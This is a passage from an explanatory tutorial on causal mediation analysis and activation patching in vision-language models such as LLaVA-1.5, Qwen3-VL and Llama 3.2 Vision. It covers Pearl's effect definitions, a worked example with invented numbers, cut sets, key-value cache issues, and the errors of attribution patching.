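# Causal mediation analysis of visual representations in vision-language models

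## What lies between the image and the text, and why intervene there?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. In between, it computes many millions of numbers called activations, few of which have an obvious meaning. Causal mediation analysis is a method for finding which activations carry the image's influence on the reply. A researcher changes only a chosen group of them, lets the computation continue and measures how the reply changes. The chosen group is the mediator, the internal representation through which part of the image's effect may pass.

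Such an experiment depends on where the image is when the change is made, so it helps to follow one image through one model. LLaVA-1.5, presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), is a good choice because its design is unusually simple.

### From patches to words

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a red bus in a street and asked what colour the bus is. Preprocessing first turns the image into a square of 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L, divides the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It represents each patch as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). CLIP's makers trained the encoder alongside a text network so that an image and its caption would receive similar vectors.

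In every encoder layer, the vectors exchange information through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions. Any position can draw on any other, as Neo, Ong and colleagues point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). The vector at a patch of sky can therefore hold information about the bus, so a vector's place in the grid is only a rough guide to its content.

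Next, the connector, a small two-layer network, maps each of the 576 vectors separately into the language model's input space. The first LLaVA used a single matrix instead, $H_v = W Z_v$ in the notation of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output. In the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, the connector takes vectors of 1,024 numbers and returns vectors of 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). That model's word vectors are also 5,120 numbers long.

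The connector outputs visual tokens. An ordinary token is a word or a piece of one, and the language model stores a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. A visual token is a vector of the same length, but it isn't taken from the vocabulary. Neo and colleagues note that the connector's output has no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, so we shouldn't expect the visual tokens for the part of the image showing the bus to resemble the vector for the word "bus".

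The language model, Vicuna, receives the visual tokens as a prefix to the instruction, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^l$, and each layer changes it by adding two terms:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on position $i$ alone, so attention is the only means by which information moves between positions. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side and combines their outputs. Within one head, position $i$ receives

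$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Learned matrices map the hidden states to the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$. The causal mask, $j \le i$, lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

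When the image precedes the question, the mask prevents the hidden states at the 576 visual positions from depending on the question or the reply in any of the 32 layers. Asking about the bus, for example, does not change the vectors over the bus. The model therefore has to select the information relevant to the question at the positions of the question and the answer. If the question comes first, the hidden states at the visual positions can depend on it from the first layer onward, although the visual tokens at the input still cannot, because the encoder and connector receive no text.

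The last component is the language head, a linear map that turns the final hidden state at the last position into a score, or logit, for each item in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "red" has the highest probability and the model always picks the most likely token, it outputs "red", appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation at the new last position. The model generates longer descriptions the same way, one token at a time.

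### Designs that bring the image in elsewhere

In LLaVA-1.5, the image enters the language model only once, at the input, so replacing all 576 visual tokens there replaces the whole image. This is harder in other models.

According to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), InternVL-3.5 splits an image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, encodes each tile separately and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. It merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder vectors into one token, so each tile and the thumbnail yield 16 by 16 tokens. An image of six tiles therefore produces 1,792 tokens. The bus now has one set of tokens in the tiles and another in the thumbnail, so if an experiment changes only one set, the model may still answer correctly from the other. Liu and colleagues had already built a variant of LLaVA-1.5 that encodes pieces of the image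 separately and adds a downsampled view of the whole.

Qwen3-VL also merges 2 by 2 blocks, but it supplies the image to the language model more than once. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes them through separate connectors and adds the results to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. The idea comes from DeepStack, an earlier model that takes its additional features from a higher-resolution view of the image instead of from other encoder levels. If a researcher swaps only the visual tokens at Qwen3-VL's input, the language model therefore still receives features of the original image at its first three layers.

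This matters more in some models than in others. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object from red to blue in 128 image pairs. They fed the blue version to either the input or the later layers, fed the red version to the other, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later layers received the blue version, against 5% when only the input did. In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, putting the blue version in the input alone changed 65 to 74% of the answers, while putting it in the later layers alone changed none.

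Qwen3-VL's later features do affect its answers. In a test with striped shapes, Du and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model later features with the wrong stripe orientation, which switched 20% of its answers when the input was clean and 81% when the input was mildly blurred. An intervention at one entry point therefore measures its influence given the information supplied at the other, and the result can change greatly when that information gets worse.

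Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision takes in image features through cross-attention layers instead of placing visual tokens in its sequence. It follows the design in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which adds one of these layers after every fourth self-attention layer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that in the 11-billion-parameter model, the queries come from the language model, while the keys and values come from image features that join the outputs of six encoder layers. Meta kept the language model's weights frozen while training the visual parts.

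In this design, the language model's layers never rewrite the image features, so there are no hidden states at visual positions to change. A researcher can instead intervene on the encoder's output or on what the cross-attention layers add to the text positions. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) count eight such layers among the model's 40 in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They compared five models and had to write a separate patching interface for each family. They group Qwen3-VL with the models that simply join image vectors to the text at the input. This grouping omits Qwen3-VL's injection of image features into the first three layers, a path that noise on the input tokens alone would not block.

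### Why looking is not enough

Every run of a model computes attention weights, so they can be studied without intervening. A map of these weights over the image looks like a record of what the model used, and some research on visual processing relies on such maps. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) reports "visual heads", attention heads that consistently concentrate on image tokens, in language models of several families and sizes. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) sums the weights in Llama 3.2 Vision's cross-attention layers and finds that the same image features receive the most attention across these layers.

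These facts describe the attention weights, and the formula above shows why they don't establish what influenced the answer. Position $i$ receives the product $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from position $j$, so a weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. If all the value vectors in a head were identical, the head's output would be the same however it distributed its weights. Another head may also cancel that output, or later layers may not use it. Nor does a high weight on a visual token over the bus show whether the head picked up the colour, the shape or something about the street that the encoder had mixed into that vector.

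Probes, which examine content more directly, are small classifiers, often linear, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, for instance, trained one linear classifier per layer to see how well a visual token's position in the image remains identifiable as the language model processes it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) make this objection central in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They argue that the link between a representation and a property is a correlation, and that a representation may contain information by coincidence. They add that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model's representations already contained.

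A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Suppose a hidden state encodes the colour of a bus along one direction, and every later matrix, including the language head, maps that direction to zero. A linear probe would decode the colour without error, but changing red to blue along that direction would not change any logit.

To intervene, the researcher runs the model on a photograph of a red bus, overwrites selected hidden states with those from a run on a blue bus, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If "blue" becomes more probable, the replacement caused the increase, because nothing else in the run differed. If the probabilities don't change, this particular replacement had no effect on them, even if a probe can decode the colour from those states. The inference is less reliable when the replacement creates activations unlike any the model normally produces,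 because these can disturb the output for reasons unrelated to colour.

Editing the photograph would also show that the answer depends on the bus's colour. But attention in the encoder can spread a local edit over many of the 576 vectors, and the language model then processes all of them, so the edit doesn't show which vectors mattered or at which layer. A change to the hidden states, by contrast, can be confined to one position in one layer.

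### Where the method comes from

The underlying question comes from statistics, where a mediator might be a patient's blood pressure. In 1992 Robins and Greenland asked what share of a treatment's effect bypasses a given intermediate variable, for example how far giving up smoking prevents heart attacks other than through hypertension. They called this share the pure direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. In 2001 Judea Pearl adopted the definition, renamed the effect "natural" and, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, extended the analysis of paths to nonlinear systems. With patients this requires strong assumptions, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues, who brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, saw that a network removes this obstacle because the same sentence can be run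 under any intervention. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to single hidden states, testing which of them could restore a factual answer after noise had obscured the subject of the sentence. Palit, Pandey and colleagues, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), added the noise to the image instead. They used BLIP, in which the question's tokens take in the image by cross-attention before a separate decoder writes the answer. They describe the result as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model.

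## How are total, direct and indirect effects defined here?

In the earlier example, the blue-bus run is the source run, which supplies the hidden states, and the red-bus run is the base run, which receives them. Replacing hidden states in this way is called activation patching.

Let $x_s$ be the source image and $x_b$ the base image, with the same prompt in both runs. $M(x)$ is the value the mediator takes when the model processes image $x$. The output $Y(x, m)$ is a single number, such as the logit of a word, that depends on the image $x$ and the mediator's value $m$. In an ordinary run, $m$ is $M(x)$. Patching sets $m$ independently of $x$, so $Y(x_b, M(x_s))$ is the output when the model receives the base image but the mediator holds its value from the source run.

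The definitions that Pearl gave in 2001 are differences between such outputs. For the change from base to source, the total effect (TE), the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x_s, M(x_s)) - Y(x_b, M(x_b))$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x_s, M(x_b)) - Y(x_b, M(x_b))$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x_b, M(x_s)) - Y(x_b, M(x_b))$$

The total effect is the change in the output when the source image replaces the base image. The direct effect is the change when the source image replaces the base image but the mediator keeps its base value, so it captures influence that bypasses the mediator. Researchers measure it by patching the mediator's base activations into the source run. The indirect effect is the change when the base image stays and only the mediator takes its source value, which researchers measure by patching the mediator's source activations into the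 base run.

The natural direct effect differs from the controlled direct effect, $Y(x_s, m) - Y(x_b, m)$, in which the researcher fixes the mediator at a chosen value $m$. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that works only together with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter fixes the aspirin at an effective dose. Setting an attention head's output to zero in both runs gives a controlled direct effect, which can differ from the natural one for the same reason. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing the mediator at any value would not block the other paths.

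### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A vision-language model receives a photograph of a banana and has to name the banana's colour. The banana is blue in the source image and yellow in the base image. $Y$ is logit(blue) minus logit(yellow), so it is positive when "blue" has the higher logit. The mediator is the set of visual tokens over the banana, called the object tokens.

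| Image | Object tokens from | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blue banana (source run) | Blue banana | +3 |
| Yellow banana (base run) | Yellow banana | −2 |
| Yellow banana | Blue banana | +1 |
| Blue banana | Yellow banana | +2 |

The total effect is 3 − (−2) = 5. Patching the blue object tokens into the base run raises $Y$ from −2 to +1, so the indirect effect is 3. With the blue image and yellow object tokens, $Y$ is +2, so the direct effect is 2 − (−2) = 4.

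The direct and indirect effects add up to 7, although the total effect is only 5. Suppose the encoder has spread the banana's colour into tokens outside the banana. The object tokens and the surrounding tokens then carry partly the same information, and either group is enough to make "blue" win. Changing the object tokens to blue raises $Y$ by 3 when the surroundings come from the yellow image, but only by 1, from +2 to +3, when the surroundings are already blue. The difference between these two increases is the interaction:

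$$I = [Y(x_s, M(x_s)) - Y(x_s, M(x_b))] - [Y(x_b, M(x_s)) - Y(x_b, M(x_b))]$$

Here $I$ = 1 − 3 = −2, so TE = NDE + NIE + $I$ = 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. In a linear model the interaction is always zero, so TE = NDE + NIE. If "blue" had won only when both groups of tokens were blue, the interaction would have been positive, and NDE + NIE would have been less than TE.

Pearl proved an identity that holds with or without interaction. It combines the direct effect of the change from base to source with the indirect effect of the reverse change:

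$$\mathrm{TE}(b \to s) = \mathrm{NDE}(b \to s) - \mathrm{NIE}(s \to b)$$

The reverse indirect effect starts from the source run and puts in the yellow object tokens, which lowers $Y$ from +3 to +2, an effect of −1. Subtracting this from the direct effect gives the total effect, 4 − (−1) = 5. This identity always holds because both terms on the right contain $Y(x_s, M(x_b))$, which cancels. The indirect effect of 3 minus the reverse direct effect of 1 − 3 = −2 also gives 5.

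### Two shares for the same tokens

In the banana example, the share of the effect that the object tokens carry can be calculated in two ways. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 3/5. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, then dividing by the total effect, gives 1/5. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes the indirect effect as the part of the response explained by mediation, and the total minus the direct effect as the part owed to mediation. The 3/5 share measures how much of the effect the object tokens are sufficient to produce alone, and the 1/5 share measures how much of it is lost without them.

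Some statisticians define the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so the two parts always sum to the total. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) adopts this definition and relates it to the older terms of Robins and Greenland. In those terms, the banana's total effect is a pure direct effect of 4 plus a total indirect effect of 1, or a total direct effect of 2 plus a pure indirect effect of 3. Pearl objects that an indirect effect defined by subtraction is redundant and doesn't describe a change in the same direction as the total effect. Readers who see the term "natural indirect effect" therefore have to check which run received the activations.

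Most studies of vision-language models patch from source to base and report the larger kind of share. The mediation fraction is

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{\mathrm{NIE}}{\mathrm{TE}} = \frac{Y(x_b, M(x_s)) - Y(x_b, M(x_b))}{Y(x_s, M(x_s)) - Y(x_b, M(x_b))}$$

or 0.6 for the object tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use the name for the contributions of single attention heads, and Liu and colleagues likewise use the total effect to normalise their indirect effects across samples. Other papers speak of restoration. The fraction becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero, and nothing confines it to the range from 0 to 1.

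The fractions of several mediators also don't have to add up to 1. When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of the language model GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together gave 112.3. For attention heads, the sum stayed within 11.3% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model they tested, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. Additivity should therefore be tested for each kind of component.

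### Why a network makes both halves computable

Both natural effects pair one image with the mediator value that the other image produces. In medicine, the equivalent experiment would give an untreated patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Pearl explains that the only way to learn that amount is to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland noted this problem in 1992, and according to Pearl, researchers abandoned natural effects for the next nine years.

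Statisticians can still estimate average effects in a population if they accept certain assumptions. One of these is cross-world independence, which nobody can check directly. It requires the outcome at a given treatment and mediator value to be independent of the mediator value that another treatment would have produced, once the analysis accounts for suitable background variables.

A network can process both images with the same weights and prompt, so the researcher can compute $Y(x_b, M(x_s))$ directly. The researcher needs statistics only to generalise the effect beyond this pair of images.

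*CausalPrune* (2026), which proposes a way to discard visual tokens to save computation, defines natural effects for single visual tokens and still invokes the older assumption of cross-world independence to identify them. This assumption holds trivially in a deterministic network with fixed inputs, because no random variation remains. The paper also claims that its formulas need only a forward pass, without any intervention. That claim is harder to accept, because the researcher has to intervene to pair a visual token with the mediator value that a zero vector in its place would have produced. No ordinary run on a given image and prompt produces that combination.

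### What the researcher still chooses

The definitions do not specify which images to compare, which activations to treat as the mediator or how to measure the output. Each of these choices changes what the resulting effect measures.

When the two images show a blue and a yellow banana, the effects concern why the model favours "blue" over "yellow". If the base image had shown an empty table, with $Y$ = 0, the total effect would have been 3 instead of 5, and it would have included the effect of there being a banana at all. Schaumlöffel and colleagues made this kind of comparison by using a diffusion model to paint the object out of the base image. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) did the same with another inpainting model, LaMa, on up to 50 image pairs per model tested. Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to all the visual tokens instead of using a second photograph, so their total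 effect is the difference between giving the model the image and giving it practically no visual information.

The mediator may be one attention head, the tokens over an object or a whole layer. A layer can mediate a large fraction of the total effect even when a single head in it mediates a small one, as happens with neurons in GPT-2.

Vig and colleagues measured effects as the proportional change in the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, which makes the total effect about 92.6. They found their results robust to other measures, but this won't always be the case. If "blue" and "yellow" were the only possible answers about the banana, the logit differences of +3, −2 and +1 would correspond to probabilities of 95%, 12%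 and 73% for "blue". Using probabilities instead of logit differences would raise the mediation fraction from 0.6 to 0.73. If the researcher counted only which word was more probable, patching the object tokens would change the answer from "yellow" to "blue", and the fraction would be 1.

### A mediation fraction of 1 by construction

One choice of mediator settles the result before the experiment begins. Take as the mediator all the visual tokens at LLaVA-1.5's input, the only point where the image enters the language model. With the prompt $t$ fixed, the output depends on the mediator alone, so $Y(x, m) = g(m, t)$ for some function $g$. Patching the source tokens into the base run then gives

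$$Y(x_b, M(x_s)) = g(M(x_s), t) = Y(x_s, M(x_s))$$

The patched run reproduces the source run exactly, so the indirect effect equals the total effect, the direct effect is zero, and the mediation fraction is 1 whenever the total effect isn't zero. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so a model with random weights would produce the same fraction. Vig and colleagues noted the equivalent for text, where patching all neurons at once makes the indirect effect equal to the total effect "by definition".

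The visual tokens form a cut set, a set of activations that every path from the image to the text must cross. The complete output of the vision encoder is another. Higher up in the language model, the visual positions alone are no longer a cut set, because the text positions have already taken in some of the image through attention. The hidden states at all $n$ positions after any layer $l$ do form one for the first generated word. Layer $l+1$ computes only from these states, the next layer only from its results, and so on up to the logits:

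$$Y = g_l(h_1^l, h_2^l, \dots, h_n^l)$$

If the researcher replaces all $n$ states, the remaining layers receive the same input as in the source run. After the last layer, replacing the state at the last position is enough, because the language head computes the first word from that position alone.

These facts determine parts of many published curves in advance. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that patch the image tokens, the question's tokens and the last position separately, layer by layer. In LLaVA-1.5, patching the image tokens at the input must restore the whole effect, and so must patching the last position after the final layer. Patching the question's other tokens must restore nothing at either point, because they are identical in both runs at the input and the language head doesn't use them after the final layer. Only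 results from the layers in between can show how the model moves visual information.

### Where the cut-set result fails

The derivation assumes that the image affects the output only through the chosen activations. For Qwen3-VL, a cut set must therefore either include the features added at the first three layers or consist of the hidden states at all positions after the third layer. For Llama 3.2 Vision, a cut set partway through the model must include both the hidden states and the image features that later cross-attention layers use. Replacing the image features before any cross-attention layer uses them is simpler.

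Patching normally copies each vector to the same position in the other run. This is harder in models such as InternVL-3.5, where the number of visual tokens depends on the image's size. If the source image yields more tokens than the base image, some vectors have no counterpart, and the text after the image starts at a different position. The image can then also influence the reply through the number of tokens. Using two images of the same size avoids these problems, which is one advantage of making the base image by editing the source.

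The result for a whole layer also covers only the first generated word. A model caches the keys and values of earlier positions in every layer and reuses them for each new word. If a researcher patches all positions after layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, the keys and values in layers 11 to 32 come from the source image, but those in layers 1 to 10 come from the base image. The first word matches the source run, but the second is computed from layer 1 again and uses the base image's keys and values through layer 10. Patching the visual tokens at the input prevents this, because every layer then computes its keys and values from the source tokens. The words already generated also become a second mediator, since they depend on the image and influence later words.

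### Dividing the cut set

Patching a complete cut set always gives a fraction of 1, so an experiment can be informative only if it patches part of the set. The simplest way to divide the set is by token position. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports such a test on nine models with image pairs like a blue and a yellow banana. At a selected layer, patching only the image tokens retained 97 to 101% of the effect of patching the full sequence in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in Qwen2-VL. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers in any model.

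For Qwen2-VL, the two parts don't account for more than a quarter of the effect. The paper suggests that this model moves some visual information into the text positions. If so, that information rarely changes the answer unless the image tokens change too. This would be an interaction like the one in the banana example, but with the opposite sign. The paper's stronger conclusion, that text tokens provide no causal information about the decision, goes beyond this evidence, because counting changed answers misses shifts in the logits that are too small to change the answer.

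A researcher can also divide the cut set by layer or by component. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* includes a check in which the same group of tokens is patched in three neighbouring layers at once, in case the information is spread across them. A single vector can be divided by direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 that is supposed to represent colour, the patch

$$m' = m_b + \big(u^\top (m_s - m_b)\big)\,u$$

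replaces only the component of $m_b$ along $u$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

Pearl's path-specific effects divide an effect by the route it takes through the model. For each computation, the researcher chooses which inputs respond to the source image and which keep their base values. For example, to isolate a route through the question, the question's positions would attend to the source image's tokens, while the answer position would attend to the base image's tokens and the question's altered representations. Pearl shows that some path-specific effects cannot be estimated from population data even when the direct and indirect effects can. In a network, the researcher can compute them because every layer's inputs are available.

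### An early division among encoders

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied mediation analysis to gender bias in GLIP, a model that detects objects and writes no text. GLIP receives an image and a list of object categories. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a deep-fusion encoder that combines their features. The bias score is

$$\mathrm{BIAS} = \sum_{o} \left| \mathrm{FPR}(o, \text{male}) - \mathrm{FPR}(o, \text{female}) \right|$$

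where FPR, the false positive rate, measures how often GLIP detects an object $o$ that isn't there in images of one gender. GLIP wrongly detected most pets and indoor objects more often in images of women, and most vehicles more often in images of men.

Weng and colleagues then masked the pixels that showed a person. On the MSCOCO dataset, the bias score fell by 32.57%, from 1.434 to 0.967. For PASCAL-SENTENCE, the published abstract gives a reduction of 12.63%, but the revised paper gives 12.98%, which matches its reported drop from 0.763 to 0.664. The first version listed the starting score as 1.369, which fits neither percentage.

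Each of these shares is the total effect of masking the input, divided by the original bias score, and can be calculated without looking inside GLIP. They are therefore not mediation fractions, although Weng and colleagues present them as the bias that image features account for. Masking also removes the whole person, including posture and clothing, so the reduction cannot be attributed to gender alone. Even a model without gender bias would not score zero. When Weng and colleagues randomly split the MSCOCO images of men into two halves and compared them, the score was 0.278, and for women it was 0.359. Part of the original score of 1.434 is therefore probably chance variation, which masking cannot be expected to remove.

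Mediation is measured by keeping the input image intact and setting the image encoder's attention heads to the values they have under masking. This produced about 53% of the masking effect, which corresponds to the fraction mediated by the attention heads. Replacing the encoder's complete output would have given 100%, because the image reaches the rest of GLIP only through the encoder.

Doing the same with the attention heads in the deep-fusion encoder lowered the MSCOCO score by up to 0.260, or 56% of the masking effect. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the encoders run in sequence, and the same influence can pass through both. By these figures, the deep-fusion heads matter about as much as the image encoder's, although Weng and colleagues rank the image encoder first.

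In the text, they replaced "man" and "woman" with "person", which reduced the bias score by 15.48% on MSCOCO and 5.64% on PASCAL-SENTENCE. They conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text does. But the two edits are very different, and GLIP's text input is little more than a list of object names, as they acknowledge. Intervening on both encoders together reduced the bias more than intervening on either one alone, but by less than the sum of the separate reductions, so the two contributions overlap, as with the banana's tokens.

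## How is such an experiment run and scored?

An activation patching experiment needs three runs for each pair of images: the source run, the base run and a patched run, which repeats the base run with some activations copied from the source. The usual procedure has eight steps.

1. Make pairs of images that differ in one respect and call for different answers to the same prompt. Keep the pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images.
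2. Run the model on the source image and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the base image.
4. Match the token positions of the two runs.
5. Choose a site. This means a component (a layer of the vision encoder, the encoder's output, the connector's output, or a layer or attention head of the language model) and a set of positions.
6. Run the model on the base image again, overwrite the activations at the site with the stored ones and let the rest of the model compute as usual.
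7. Compute the same score for all three runs.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for the other sites, including control sites that should matter less, and average over the pairs.

In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B for the value of one bar in pairs of bar charts. When the bar's height differed by one axis tick between the charts, each model read both charts correctly in about 95% of pairs. When the axis scale differed instead, Qwen2.5-VL read both correctly in 72% of pairs and InternVL3.5 in 85%. They patched only pairs that both models had read correctly, so their results concern how the models succeed and can't explain the failures.

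Positions are easy to match when both images have the same size, but the researcher must still decide which visual tokens belong to an object. Niu and colleagues selected every token whose grid cell overlapped the object by at least one pixel. InternVL3.5 had 16 by 16 tokens per chart and Qwen2.5-VL had 48 by 48, so one InternVL3.5 token covered as much of the chart as nine Qwen2.5-VL tokens. Patching the connector's output where the bar's height had changed restored 94% of the effect in InternVL3.5 but 78% in Qwen2.5-VL. Expanding the Qwen2.5-VL selection to whole blocks of 3 by 3 tokens, so that the patches covered similar areas in both models, raised its share to 91% and closed most of the gap.

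Patching the lower part of the same bar, which looks identical in both charts, served as a comparison and still restored 33 to 49% of the effect. Attention in the encoder may have carried information about the height into the lower part's tokens, and a token on the border can cover pixels from both parts. The difference between the two sites, 0.45 to 0.49, is therefore more informative than either figure.

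Two quick checks can catch errors in the code or in the matching of positions. Copying the base run's own activations back into it must leave the score unchanged, and patching a complete cut set must reproduce the source run. When many sites are tested, the best one will look better than it is because of chance. Niu and colleagues guarded against this in a later experiment by choosing their layers on 100 queries and measuring the effect on 400 others from different charts.

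Some experiments patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, did this with the outputs of feed-forward networks in GPT-2 XL. The joint effect typically peaked at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so they advise trying single layers first. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, windows of three layers showed the same pattern as single layers. The results may differ because each feed-forward output adds something new to the hidden state, whereas overwriting a whole hidden state already replaces everything the earlier layers put there.

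### The first pass and the cache

A model writes its reply in two phases. The first pass processes the whole prompt, including the visual tokens, and yields the first word. Each later pass processes only the newest word and takes the keys and values of earlier positions from the key-value cache. Leaving out normalisation, layer $m$ computes them from the hidden state below it:

$$k_i^m = W_K^m h_i^{m-1}, \qquad v_i^m = W_V^m h_i^{m-1}$$

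Overwriting $h_i^l$ during the first pass therefore changes the cache only in the layers above $l$. In LLaVA-1.5, a patch at the connector's output changes the cache in all 32 layers, and a patch after layer 20 changes it in the last 12. A patch after layer 32 doesn't change the cache. It can change the first word if it covers the last position, but it can affect later words only through that word.

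A late patch may therefore seem less important for a long answer simply because less of it survives. To avoid this, the researcher can patch the same positions in every layer, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* does in some experiments.

Attention heads need particular care because each head runs again for every new word. Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched single heads only at the prompt positions. If a head retrieves an object's right edge from the image only while the model is writing the third coordinate of a bounding box, the patch would miss that step and the head would score close to zero. Attention knockout raises the same issue because each new word produces new queries, so the researcher has to apply the block on every pass.

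Teacher forcing avoids repeated passes by appending a fixed answer to the prompt and running the model once on the whole sequence. The researcher then reads off the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. Because of the causal mask, the prompt's hidden states don't depend on the answer, so patching the prompt positions in this single pass gives the same probabilities as patching them in a first pass over the prompt and then generating the same answer from the cache.

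### The cost and a cheaper estimate

Each combination of layer and position requires its own full forward pass, a computation from the input to the logits (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). With $N$ pairs and $S$ sites, an experiment takes $N(S+2)$ passes. Patching three groups of tokens in each of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 takes 98 passes per pair. For 50 pairs, patching each of the model's 1,024 attention heads takes 51,300 passes, and patching each visual token in each layer takes more than 900,000.

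Attribution patching replaces most of these passes with an estimate. Let $a$ be an activation in the base run, $\delta$ the difference between its source and base values, and $Y$ the score. The gradient $\nabla_a Y$ measures how fast the score changes when each number in $a$ changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate holds all the way to the source value:

$$Y(a+\delta) - Y(a) \approx \nabla_a Y \cdot \delta$$

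One backward pass through the base run gives the gradients for all activations, so two forward passes and this one backward pass per pair are enough to estimate the effect of every site.

The estimate fails where the response is strongly curved. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions and gives one a weight of 0.999. If a patch lowers that position's attention score by 10, the weight falls to about 0.04. But the softmax is almost flat at 0.999, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.01. *AtP* (2024) documents many such false negatives for queries and keys. To avoid them, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

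Overestimates also occur. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between a language model's components. The two agreed only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and judging by the fitted line, the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

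$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of $\delta$. The first term depends on everything downstream of the patched component. In three model families, this network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections that used only the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

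Zhang and Wang compute the first term with a second backward pass and add it to the estimate. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into $K$ steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. With five steps, the error on Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 82%. They propose correcting only the components with poor reliability scores. But computing the score already requires computing the single-step correction, so this saves computation only when the correction takes several steps.

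Another option is to take the gradient halfway between the base and source activations, where the quadratic part of the error cancels. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that such estimates came close to the true effect at the position where the model's answer is read out. But estimating the effects of single components requires a separate run for each one at its own midpoint, which loses most of the saving in computation.

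Zhang and Wang tested only language models, with up to 9 billion parameters. The estimate may be less accurate for images, because its leading error grows with the square of $\delta$, and removing an object or adding strong noise changes the visual tokens a lot. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing the visual tokens ranked highest by a related gradient method did less damage than removing the object's tokens, which is also reason for caution. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist sites for real patching. The shortlist will miss any sites that the method wrongly ranks low, so the researcher should also patch a random sample of low-ranked sites.

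### Scores for a single word

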